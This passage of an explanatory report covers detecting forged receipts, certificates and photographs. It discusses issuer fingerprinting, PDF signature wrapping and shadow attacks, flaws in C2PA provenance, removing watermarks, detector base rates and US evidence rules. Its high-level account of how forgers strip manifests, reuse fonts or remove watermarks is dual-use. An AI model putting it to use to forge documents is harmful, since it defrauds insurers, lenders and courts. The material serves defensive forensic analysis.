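None of these clues proves tampering. Some issuers add a second revision when they sign a document, and some create their PDFs with the same tools that forgers use. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* therefore proposes learning what is normal for each issuer. Its tool is meant for PDF sick-leave certificates from French online doctors' services. It records the fonts, producer names, number of revisions and QR codes in a set of genuine certificates from one issuer. It then flags a new certificate that has, for example, a font that none of the genuine ones had.

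Each rule that a file breaks has a score of up to 100, and each group of rules, such as those on fonts, takes its highest score s. The total is

S = max( Σ(w × s) / Σw, 0.9 × the highest s )

where w is the weight of each group. A file with a total of up to 49 counts as consistent with the issuer, 50 to 69 as suspicious, and 70 or more as falsified. Suppose a forger leaves an editor's name in the metadata (85 points, weight 0.35) and adds a new font (65 points, weight 0.30). All the weights add up to 1.30, so the weighted average is 37.9. The other term is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5, so the file counts as falsified. A new font alone gives 58.5, which sends the file to a person.

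The researchers tested TrustPaper on certificates from two invented issuers, because real ones contain health data. They changed the issue date or the QR code in six ways, with 60 files for each.

| Change to the file | Flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date in a new font, saved as an extra revision | 60 of 60 | 63.0 |
| Date in a new font, file exported again | 60 of 60 | 63.0 or 76.5 |
| Date in a new font, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 58.5 |
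| QR code removed, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 63.0 |
| QR code replaced with one for another site, original metadata restored | 60 of 60 | 54.0 |
| Date in the page's own font, original metadata restored | 0 of 60 | 0 |
| None (genuine file) | 0 of 60 | 0 |

TrustPaper flagged all 300 forgeries by less informed attackers and none of the 60 genuine files. However, its rules are fixed and each issuer's files follow one pattern, so every file in a group got the same result. The 300 forgeries therefore amount to ten different cases and the 60 genuine files to two, which is too few to estimate how often TrustPaper would flag real certificates. It would flag genuine certificates whenever an issuer updated its software, until someone approved a new fingerprint.

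The test supports using a separate fingerprint for each issuer. With general rules that applied to every issuer, the same tool gave every file, genuine or forged, a score of 49.5 and flagged them all. Because each issuer needs its own fingerprint, the method is practical for a lender that sees statements from a few dozen banks, but not for an insurer that sees receipts from thousands of shops.

The more serious weakness is that a forger can reuse the page's own font. The AI coding agents in the underwriter study kept the issuers' fonts when they rewrote bank statements, so a forger no longer needs to know much about PDFs to try this. But many programs embed only the characters that a document uses, so the font in the file may lack a character the forger needs, such as a 7.

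### Signed PDFs

A digital signature can reveal an edit even if the forger makes no mistakes. The issuer's software calculates a hash, a short number that changes if any byte of the file changes, and signs it with a private key that only the issuer has. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit has changed.

A PDF signature covers a stated range of bytes, and the format allows some additions after signing, which makes signatures less secure. In signature wrapping, an attacker moves the signed bytes elsewhere in the file and puts false content in their place. A vulnerable viewer checks the moved bytes but displays the false content. In a shadow attack, the attacker hides content in a document before someone else signs it, and later reveals it with an addition that the viewer treats as harmless.

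Shadow attacks are a greater danger for contracts than for bank statements, because a customer doesn't prepare the statement that a bank signs. An office can guard against both attacks by extracting and reading the signed version instead of relying on the viewer's "valid" message.

A forger's easier option is to submit an unsigned copy. TrustPaper reports that most certificates carry no signature, so a missing one rarely looks odd. A missing signature is useful evidence only if the office knows that the issuer signs everything and can ask for the signed file.

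### C2PA manifests

The main standard for signing photographs, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record called a manifest to a file. *Interoperable Provenance Authentication of Broadcast Media* (2024) describes the manifest's parts. The camera or editing program first writes assertions, such as the time of capture or the edits made. One of these is a hash of the image data, which ties the manifest to that exact file. The camera or program then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it, attaching a certificate that identifies the signer.

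A program called a validator recalculates the file's hash, verifies the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted companies. If someone has changed a pixel without signing the file again, the new hash won't match the original.

A valid manifest proves that the signer made certain statements about the file and that neither the file nor the statements have changed since, but not that the statements are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out that a manifest can be valid while claiming that a person made an AI-generated image. A camera will also sign a genuine photograph of a forged receipt.

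A missing manifest proves almost nothing about whether a file was altered. C2PA states in its security notes that the standard does not protect against someone removing the whole manifest. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file also remove it. A forger can therefore edit a signed photograph and submit a screenshot of it, which looks like any honestly forwarded picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) describes another attack, in which the forger signs the edited file again with a different tool. The validator then reports a valid signature, so a user has to check who signed the file and whether that signer would know anything about the original.

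Very few images carry a manifest so far. IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, regularly samples pictures on news websites. In July 2026, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen of the 15 were valid, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI signed six, IPTC four, Adobe three and Canva two, and no camera maker signed any.

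At that rate, a missing manifest is almost no reason for suspicion. If 0.22% of genuine photographs had a manifest and no forgeries did, a missing manifest would be only 1.002 times as likely in a forgery as in a genuine photograph.

Phones may change this. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, reports that Google's Pixel 10 phones support it. Adoption is slower in professional cameras. In May, Canon (2026) announced a signing system for two camera models, aimed at news organisations and available at first only in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

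### The flaw in Nikon's camera

Signing can fail in the camera itself, as it did in Nikon's Z6III. Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a fault on 4 September. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the photographer Adam Horshack had found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture from another source.

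Horshack later generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and used a second camera to place it in a suitable file. The signing camera then added its signature, as if it had taken the picture. The signed file contained an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen.

Nikon suspended the service and announced that it would invalidate the certificates it had issued. But the common validators did not check by default whether a company had revoked a certificate. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported one of Horshack's signatures as valid more than six months after Nikon had revoked the certificate. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported the same signature as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation. Nikon's service was still disabled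 in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

Golaszewski and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, found several other problems in the standard that would matter to an insurer:

- The signature doesn't cover the trusted timestamp, so an attacker can replace it without detection. A photograph of storm damage could then appear to date from after the policy began.
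- Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores its GPS location in a part of the file that the signature leaves out. The researchers changed the location, and a validator displayed the false one.
- Certificates expire. An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of the standard passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

Researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence. That is sensible advice about times, places and signers' identities, but the hash is still reliable, so a forger without a usable signing key can't alter the pixels and keep the original signature valid. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

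### Watermarks from image generators

Some AI companies mark what their models produce. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's SynthID, an invisible watermark that an encoder adds to the finished picture and a matching decoder detects. Because the mark is in the pixels, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a manifest. PPC Land reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026. OpenAI now puts both SynthID and a C2PA manifest on images from ChatGPT and its API, except those from older models it plans to retire, such as GPT-Image-1.

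Checking for a watermark is an easy way to catch someone who uploads a receipt to a chat assistant and submits the result, because the watermark covers the whole file. The check is much less likely to work when a forger pastes only the changed number back into the original.

As with whole-image detectors, the evidence shrinks with the share of the image that the model drew. If a fully marked image scores 50 standard deviations above an unmarked one, an image with a marked patch covering 1% of it would score only about 0.5, which is within chance variation. A decoder that examined only the patch would score 5, because it would exclude noise from the other pixels, but it would have to know where to look. Real decoders don't work exactly like this.

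Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists two common reasons for an unclear result, that the edit was too small or that the picture had too little detail to hold a watermark. Both apply to a few black digits on white paper. Google doesn't say how large an edit must be to give a clear result, but this would be easy to test on forgeries like those in *AIForge-Doc*.

Detecting a watermark doesn't prove fraud either. OpenAI warns that its signals don't show how much its tools changed, so a crooked receipt that a customer asked ChatGPT to straighten gets the same result as a forged one. A detected watermark is still a good reason to ask for the original file. The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that the file is genuine, because a forger can use a model that adds none or strip the mark. Wu and colleagues' review of image models cites MarkNull, a method that removes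 watermarks while keeping the picture natural.

The Gemini app allows about ten image checks a day and recognises only Google's own output, though the separate SynthID Detector covers partners' output, including OpenAI's, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI's checking service is free up to a limit, but commercial fraud prevention doesn't qualify for higher limits.

### The European marking duty

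Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires providers of AI systems to put marks of this kind, in a form that software can detect, on generated or manipulated images, audio, video and text. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. OpenAI has signed the voluntary code of practice that explains how to do this.

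The duty exempts assistance with standard editing and systems that don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Sharpening a photograph would probably be exempt, while changing the total on a receipt should not be. But the duty applies to the company that provides the system, and someone who runs an open model at home can skip the marking step.

In practice, an edited native PDF may carry no watermark. According to OpenAI, the code of practice requires no watermark in text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) or in snippets of code. A coding agent that changes one balance in a bank statement writes a short program and a few digits, so neither would need a watermark. OpenAI adds C2PA metadata to PDFs that users export from its supported tools, but a forger can remove it.

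### Marks that reveal tampering

The owner of a genuine picture can mark it in advance so that any later edit shows. According to *Mask Image Watermarking* (2025), EditGuard hides a plain-coloured template in the picture and later tries to recover it. Damage to the recovered template shows where someone edited the picture. *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (Song, Luo and Wan, 2025) adds a faint pattern that makes a standard program for outlining objects detect nothing in the picture. An edit breaks the pattern, so the program outlines the edited area.

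Full regeneration is a problem for these marks too, because it disturbs them across the whole picture. *ReliaGuard* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mark designed to survive it. When adding the mark, the method passes the picture through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2 and adjusts the mark until it remains readable afterwards. A neural network then looks for places where the mark is weaker than in the surrounding area.

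ReliaGuard reached an IoU of 0.95 on spliced edits and 0.86 on fully regenerated ones, where the best earlier method reached about 0.41. After ordinary image processing, it scored 0.86 on spliced edits and 0.81 on regenerated ones. These results are far better than those of the released tools that search for camera traces, as expected, since the network searches for a known mark.

Edits to a few characters on a page are harder to locate. Wang and colleagues set their threshold so that about 1% of the untouched background in regenerated images would be flagged by mistake. On a receipt where the forger changed 1% of the image, the falsely flagged area would be about as large as the edit, so the IoU could be only about 0.5 even if the method flagged the whole edit. *Dual-Guard* (2026), which watermarks AI-generated images, detected 99.3% of images with added text but found only 47% of the altered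 area, because letters change only a few thin strokes in each block of pixels. *StableGuard* (2025) tested how well its watermark survives when 10% to 90% of the image changes, which is far more than a forged total would change.

Watermarks like EditGuard's are deliberately fragile, and *RecoverMark* (2026) warns that an attacker can remove them before or after making an edit. A missing watermark would look suspicious only if the examiner knew that every genuine copy had one.

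The larger obstacle is that someone has to place the mark before the forger gets the file. A shop can't mark the photograph of a receipt, because its till prints on paper and the claimant takes the photograph. An insurer could mark photographs taken in its own claims app, but the app could also upload them immediately, which would leave little time to edit them. Neither measure would stop a claimant from photographing a forged printout.

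### Asking the issuer

The most reliable check is to ask whoever issued the document or, for a payment, to find it in the bank's own records. This tests the fact the document is supposed to prove, so it works however good the edit is or however often the file has been compressed. Wu and colleagues recommend that staff compare screenshots of transfers with the ledger and confirm new payment instructions by calling an independently verified number.

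The office should find the shop's phone number somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could have replaced the one on it with an accomplice's.

Some issuers make the check easier with a QR code that leads to a page on their website. A forger can replace the code with one that leads to a copy of that page, so the office has to check the web address. It also has to compare the page with the document, because a forger can leave the genuine code in place and change only the printed date. TrustPaper's rules don't include this comparison, which might have caught the 60 forgeries TrustPaper missed if the page showed the true date. A better design puts the main facts in the code itself, signed by the issuer, so an office can check them without a website.

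An issuer can also keep the original image and compare a submitted copy with it. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes a test of this approach with 6,000 edited images, whose edits cover 1% to 25% of the picture. A program finds the matching original among registered images, then lines the two up and looks for differences. This works only for images that someone registered before the dispute.

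A bank record exposes an inflated total, but it doesn't show what the customer bought, so it wouldn't reveal the change if an employee replaced a bottle of wine with a meal on the receipt and kept the same total. A dishonest shop can also confirm a false receipt, and many small shops can't find an old cash sale. The office should get the record from the bank or the employer's own card account, not from the claimant.

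### Cost, privacy and honest customers

Calling the shop about every receipt isn't worth the expense. If 2% of receipts have totals inflated by an average of 65.00, even a check that catches every one saves an average of only 1.30 per receipt, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of staff time. If 2% of loan applications are fraudulent and each would lose the lender 20,000, a check that catches every one saves an average of 400 per application. It therefore makes sense to contact the issuer about large claims and files that another check has flagged. Software can match receipts against a company card account for much less, so an employer can do that for every claim.

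Privacy concerns limit the use of both issuer records and signed photographs. An insurer generally needs the customer's consent, or some other legal basis, to get bank records, and a bank statement reveals far more than one purchase. Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, object that a signed photograph's metadata can include the creator's identity and location.

Protecting privacy has also made C2PA easier to attack. Its designers allow a camera to leave the location outside the signature so that people can remove it later, which let the researchers change the location recorded by the Pixel unnoticed. The designers also made checks for revoked certificates optional because each online query can reveal something about who is looking at which file. Golaszewski and colleagues suggest downloading lists of revoked certificates instead, which would avoid most of that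 exposure, but the standard forbids these lists.

The people with the fewest credentials are often honest, such as customers with old phones, people who received a photograph through a messaging app, and people who paid cash at a market stall. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) says that missing credentials leave a file's origin unresolved, and an office should treat it as unresolved. The office can speed up claims that arrive with a valid signature or a matching payment, but rejecting the rest will turn away many genuine claims and stop few of the forgers who have learned to produce a signed photograph of a false receipt.

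## How much weight can a detector's verdict bear as evidence?

When a file has no signature and no issuer can confirm its contents, a detector's result may be the only technical evidence of whether someone altered it. The value of that result depends on the detector's false positive and false negative rates and on how common altered files are among those it examined.

### What a flag means

D3, the best detector that McConvey and colleagues ran on the CIFAR corpus, flagged 46.9% of the fakes and 22.4% of the genuine photographs. If a claims office ran D3 on 1,000 photographs, 50 of them altered, and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 23 altered photographs and 213 genuine ones. Only about one in ten flagged photographs would be altered.

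| | Altered | Genuine | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 213 | 236 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 737 | 764 |
| All | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 236 flagged photographs are altered, so a flagged photograph has about a 10% chance of being altered. A photograph that passes still has a 3.5% chance, not much lower than the 5% chance before testing.

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of a result as one number. For a flag from D3, it is the recall divided by the false positive rate, 0.469 / 0.224, or about 2.1. For a pass, it is 0.531 / 0.776, or about 0.68. To apply it, the office turns the base rate (the share of files that are altered) into odds and multiplies:

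odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

A base rate of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. A flag raises the odds to 0.11, a probability of 0.11 / 1.11, or 10%. The other three detectors in the test had likelihood ratios of about 2.0, 1.7 and 1.0 for a flag, and a ratio of 1.0 means the result does not change the odds.

The same flag from D3 means very different things at different base rates.

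| Share altered | Chance after a flag | Chance after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 34% | 15% |
| 52% (the corpus itself) | 70% | 43% |

In the corpus, 70% of D3's flags were correct because more than half the images were fake. Fakes are much rarer in the claims an office receives, so most of the customers it questioned because of a flag would have submitted genuine images.

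The chance that a flagged file is altered depends on the detector's false positive rate, the share of forgeries it catches, and how common forgeries are. At a 5% false positive rate, TruFor catches roughly 25% of the forgeries in the first version of *AIForge-Doc*. If 5% of an office's receipts were forgeries of this kind, a flagged receipt would have a 21% chance of being forged, not the 95% that the false positive rate might seem to imply. With the newer GPT-Image-2 forgeries, of which TruFor catches about 10%, the chance would be just under 10%.

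### Which error rate to improve

To make flags more convincing, a developer should usually work on false positives first. The next table keeps the base rate at 5% and changes D3's error rates.

| Recall | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Chance after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.9% | 22.4% | 2.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 22.4% | 4.5 | 19% |
| 46.9% | 2.24% | 21 | 52% |
| 46.9% | 0.224% | 209 | 92% |

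A detector that caught every fake but kept D3's false positive rate would still be wrong about four flags in five. Cutting that rate a hundredfold would make a flag strong evidence, although the detector would still miss more than half the fakes. Recall matters more when a photograph passes. In the last row, a photograph that passes still has a 2.7% chance of being altered, so the office couldn't treat it as cleared.

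A very low false positive rate is hard to measure. If a detector flagged none of the corpus's 720 genuine photographs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 genuine files with no false alarms. Those files also have to resemble the office's own, since forwarding through a messaging app raised one classifier's false positive rate from 13% to 51%.

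Most claims include several photographs, and each one can trigger a false alarm. If errors were independent, a detector with D3's false positive rate would flag at least one photograph in 92% of honest claims with ten photographs. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would do so in about 10%. Photographs from one phone tend to share the features that cause false alarms, so the real figures would be somewhat lower.

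### Scores such as "86% fake"

Many commercial tools report a percentage instead of a flag. In *86% fake*, a digital forensics specialist and two lawyers object that such scores usually come without context or alternative explanations (Zotovic, Pusey and Ramkissoon, 2026). Compression or ordinary processing might have produced the same score, and a court can't tell whether the tool accounted for that.

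A calibrated score also reflects the share of fakes in the images used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrated the tool on a collection that was half fake, so that 86% of the images scoring 0.86 were fake. That score corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. In an office where 5% of photographs are altered, a photograph with the same score has a 24% chance of being altered, and where 1% are altered, the chance is 6%. Many tools haven't been calibrated even in this way, and their scores only tend to be higher for fakes.

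An expert should state how much more often the detector gives the reported score to altered files than to genuine ones, and what kind of files were used to measure this. The judge or claims handler can then combine that figure with the other evidence.

### How often do people submit altered evidence?

Nobody has published a reliable base rate for small generative edits in insurance or expense claims. The 5% in the examples above is only an illustration.

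John Davies of the Insurance Fraud Bureau, a British industry body, told BBC News in *Fake damage and imaginary watches* that "opportunistic" customers use AI to exaggerate genuine claims. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, includes photographs of minor car and water damage that AI made look much worse.

The available numbers don't show how many claims include an edited photograph. The British insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, or about £12,700 each, according to eWEEK's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). That total covers every kind of fraud and includes brands that Aviva had recently bought. Honest John's *AI-doctored images behind 71% surge in fraudulent insurance claims* (2026) gives a growth rate, but a 71% rise could take a rate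 from 0.1% to 0.17% or from 5% to 8.6%. The same article reports a survey by the insurer Admiral, in which 27% of people didn't realise that exaggerating a claim is illegal. This suggests that many people might be tempted, but it doesn't show how many edit a photograph.

Most other figures and warnings come from companies that sell detection. In *The new face of insurance fraud?*, SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, describes organised criminals adopting generative AI at scale. Its description may be right, but a seller gains from a large estimate, and its customers may be the firms with the worst fraud problems. A vendor's figure for the share of the fraudulent documents it caught that were made with AI can't serve as a base rate either, because it leaves out honest documents and the forgeries the software missed.

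A vendor that counts flags as fraud can be badly wrong. In the example above, D3 flags 23.6% of the photographs although 5% are altered, and it would flag 22.4% if nobody had altered any. An analyst can try to correct for this:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

With D3's error rates, this gives (0.236 − 0.224) / (0.469 − 0.224), or 5%. If the false positive rate on the office's own photographs were 23.4% instead of 22.4%, the estimate would fall to about 1%. The correction is useful only for a detector with few false positives.

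A random audit would work better. An office could pick 1,000 paid claims at random and check each against the card account, the repairer or the shop. If it found 20 altered files, the true rate would probably lie between 1.3% and 3.1%. An audit like this is expensive, but the office needs to do it only occasionally, and it also produces labelled forgeries that no detector selected.

### Authenticating a photograph in a US federal court

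American federal courts admit a photograph under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering it to produce only enough evidence to support a finding that the picture is what that party claims. Usually a witness who knows the scene testifies that the photograph shows it accurately. The judge only has to conclude that a reasonable jury could believe the witness. The other side can then argue to the jury that the picture is false.

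Asking a witness to confirm a picture works fairly well when the witness remembers the disputed detail. It works less well for a small edit, because a witness may recognise the street, the car and the weather without ever having noticed the licence plate. A witness who forged the picture can also lie.

A judge may also exclude the picture under Rule 403 if the risk of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Zotovic and colleagues want judges to use their existing powers early in a case, before a jury sees a doubtful exhibit.

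### Putting a detector's result before a judge

A party that wants to use a detector normally needs an expert, and Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The expert must base the opinion on sufficient facts and reliable methods, and must have applied those methods reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges have considered whether others can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known error rate is and whether the field generally accepts it.

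D3 would do well on some of these factors. Anyone can download and test it, and McConvey and colleagues have published its error rates on relevant photographs. But those rates are high and vary with the type of image, and D3 was close to guessing on dashcam stills. A secret commercial tool may be more accurate, and secrecy protects it from forgers, but an insurer that relies on one in court is at a disadvantage because the opposing expert can't check it.

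Zotovic and colleagues consider manual analysis of metadata and file structure easier to defend, because its methods are older and other examiners can repeat them. The method does have these advantages, but two examiners can agree completely about a file that contains little evidence, such as a forwarded picture without metadata.

The law is less clear when no expert testifies, for example when a claims handler presents a printed score. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's reliability standards to such output. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025 and received more than 70 written responses, according to Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026). Some commenters saw no present problem. Others, including the American Civil Liberties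 Union, argued that parties already present AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version would ordinarily require an expert, would allow other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances, and would oblige the party to give notice. A draft note lists what a judge would usually consider:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
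- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it;
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output.

Current detectors would have most trouble showing that they were tested on material similar to the evidence in question. A high score on wholly generated images doesn't show that a tool can detect one spliced number on a receipt. The committee also suggests warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

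The May draft did not go forward because the committee wanted to hear from technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls—But Is That Such a Bad Thing?* (2026) estimates that any version is more than three years from taking effect.

### The draft rule on suspected fakes

The committee has also drafted Rule 901(c), which deals with the disputed photograph itself. A party that calls an exhibit a fake would first have to present evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that generative AI fabricated it in whole or in part, which would include changing a single number. If that party succeeded, the party offering the exhibit would have to persuade the judge that the exhibit is more likely than not authentic.

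According to the draft note, testimony from someone who knows the scene would no longer ordinarily be enough at the second step, because that person may also have been fooled. The opposing party would have to give notice before trial so that both sides had time to examine the file.

A detector's flag could start this process if a judge accepted it too readily. The first step is easy to meet, but it still requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that fabrication is more likely than not. A flag from D3 has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, so it meets that standard only if the other evidence already puts the chance of fabrication at about a third or higher. If the judge accepted a score of "86% fake" as sufficient on its own, a false positive could put the heavier burden on an honest party, who might have only a forwarded copy and their own word.

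The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra of Fordham University, has suggested listing facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, a commentary on the rulemaking, reports that the list has eight items, including missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa notes that at most two of the eight concern what someone can see or hear in the exhibit.

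These facts differ greatly in strength. Suppose 70% of altered photographs and 60% of genuine ones arrived without metadata. The absence of metadata would then have a likelihood ratio of less than 1.2, while a card statement showing a different total could have a ratio in the hundreds. Listing these facts together may lead judges to add up several weak signs that all have the same innocent cause, such as the file having been sent through WhatsApp.

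The draft also covers only generative AI. It would not apply to a total changed by hand in Photoshop, so a party might have to prove how a forger made an edit when the case depends only on whether the number is false. The committee has asked whether the rule should cover all AI, but that would still leave out manual forgery. A rule about altered digital exhibits in general would fit the problem better.

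The committee discussed both drafts with outside experts in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, told the panel that she did not expect a scientific method for detecting AI images to exist in the future. Present evidence does not support that prediction for wholly generated images, which the best detectors still identify well, but it is closer to the truth for small edits. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 901(c) remains an unapproved working draft, so federal judges still apply the old standard.

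### Steps elsewhere

Other authorities have done little to settle the question. Baker Botts reports that the federal court for eastern Virginia has confirmed its Alexandria judges plan no standing orders on AI, so lawyers there must raise doubts about exhibits case by case. The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that provide and use AI. It doesn't set rules for which photographs national courts accept, though Zotovic and colleagues cite it as an effort towards guidelines on admissibility.

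Canada has paid for testing through its AI Safety Institute's research programme, which funds a network on protecting courts from synthetic content. That network supported the CIFAR corpus. Better measurements may help judges sooner than new rules would, because any rule that refers to reliability requires error rates measured on relevant files.

Browne Jacobson's *Dishonesty in personal injury claims* explains that if a court in England finds a claimant fundamentally dishonest, it must dismiss the entire claim, including the genuine parts, unless that would cause substantial injustice. The claimant may also have to pay the defendant's costs. An injured person who inflated one receipt could lose the whole claim, and so could an honest person whom the court wrongly believed had inflated one. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 2 is far too weak to justify that risk.

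### Disputes that have reached a court

Federal courts have seen few deepfake challenges so far. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) responded. Of these, 15 (1.6%) said that a party had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of the 15 had seen it once. By November 2025 the committee's reporter had found no reported case that discussed a deepfake offered as evidence, according to testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026).

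These are counts of challenges, and nobody challenges a fake that looks genuine. In one case in the survey, a confidential informant in Texas gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a person was charged based on it. Prosecutors later dropped the case without an explanation on the docket, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa found nothing in the public record to suggest that a forensic examination had caught it. Nobody has established that the informant used generative AI.

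State courts may see more of these disputes, since they handle most family and small civil cases. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images. People in these cases often can't afford an expert, so the only detector they use may be a free one that is easy to misread.

Insurers have settled some disputes without any image analysis. In one case that Honest John describes, Admiral rejected a claim after dashcam footage showed that the car had been empty at the time. An independent record of the same event can have a much higher likelihood ratio than the verdict of any current pixel detector.

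### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing edits are easy to make, a dishonest person can more plausibly dismiss a genuine photograph as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend in 2018. Dismissing a photograph this way requires no editing skill and leaves no trace in the file.

American courts already have some protection against unfounded claims of fakery. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the court overturned the judgment for the defendant. The first step of Rule 901(c) would extend this protection,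 since a party couldn't demand an inquiry just by calling an exhibit a deepfake.

A weak detector can give a party grounds to challenge a genuine photograph, and running several weak detectors makes this more likely. If the four detectors tested on the CIFAR corpus made independent errors, 45% of genuine photographs would be flagged by at least one of them. A party who wanted to discredit a real picture could run all four and show the court only the result that helped. Courts can limit this by requiring experts to disclose every tool they ran, including those that found nothing.

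In insurance, Sarah Durkin, director of investigations at the loss adjuster Woodgate & Clark, worries that people are writing off genuine claim footage as AI (O'Hanlon, 2026, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off*). This is one investigator's concern, with no count of cases, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. It is plausible, though, because both sides can gain. A claimant can dismiss footage that shows them lifting furniture with a supposedly injured back, and an insurer can doubt a real photograph of expensive damage.

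Public warnings about fakes probably make people more likely to reject genuine evidence. In the study by Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, people wrongly rejected about half the genuine receipts and lists, and a jury that had just heard about AI forgery might well do the same. An honest party can lose the case this way, and McConvey and colleagues consider this error more damaging in court than accepting a fake.

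### Screening thousands of files and deciding one

A claims office can make good use of a weak detector if a flag only decides which files a person checks. In the example of 1,000 photographs, checking the 236 that D3 flagged would find 23 of the 50 altered ones, while checking 236 at random would find about 12. If an altered photograph inflates a claim by 500 on average, a check on a flagged file is worth up to about 50, compared with 25 for a random one.

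If the office refused everyone the same detector flagged, it would turn away 213 honest customers to stop 23 dishonest ones. A milder response does little harm when the flag is wrong. The office might ask for the original file or, as Debevoise suggests, for several photographs of the damage from different angles. A forger would then have to edit every picture consistently. An honest customer with a dented car can usually take three more photographs in a minute, if it hasn't been repaired yet.

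The detector missed 27 of the 50 altered photographs, so the office should still send a random sample of unflagged claims for checking. Otherwise it would never learn what the detector misses.

A court examining a single file has no base rate from similar files, so the starting odds come from the rest of the case, such as who held the file, who gains from it and whether other records agree. For a judge deciding what is more likely than not, a flag from D3 can matter when the other evidence is nearly balanced, since it raises a 40% chance of alteration to 58%. In a criminal trial it adds almost nothing, because a juror would already have to be 90% sure that a photograph was altered for the flag to make them 95% sure.

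A court also has time, and it can order a party to hand over the phone or the original file. An examiner with the phone can check the picture against the noise pattern of the phone's sensor, and can test the tool on other photographs from the same phone to estimate its false positive rate for that case.

Localisation can provide stronger evidence than a single score for the whole image, because it makes a prediction that someone can check. In a made-up example, if a tool marks some part of 5% of genuine receipts, and one in twenty of those false marks falls on the total, it marks the total on 0.25% of genuine receipts. If it also correctly marks the total on 15% of receipts with a forged total, a mark there has a likelihood ratio of 60, while a general flag might have a ratio of 5. The real ratio could be much lower, because tills often print totals in larger or bolder type that could attract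 false marks. Researchers could measure how often this happens on genuine receipts, and an expert who had done so could give a court much more useful evidence than a percentage.
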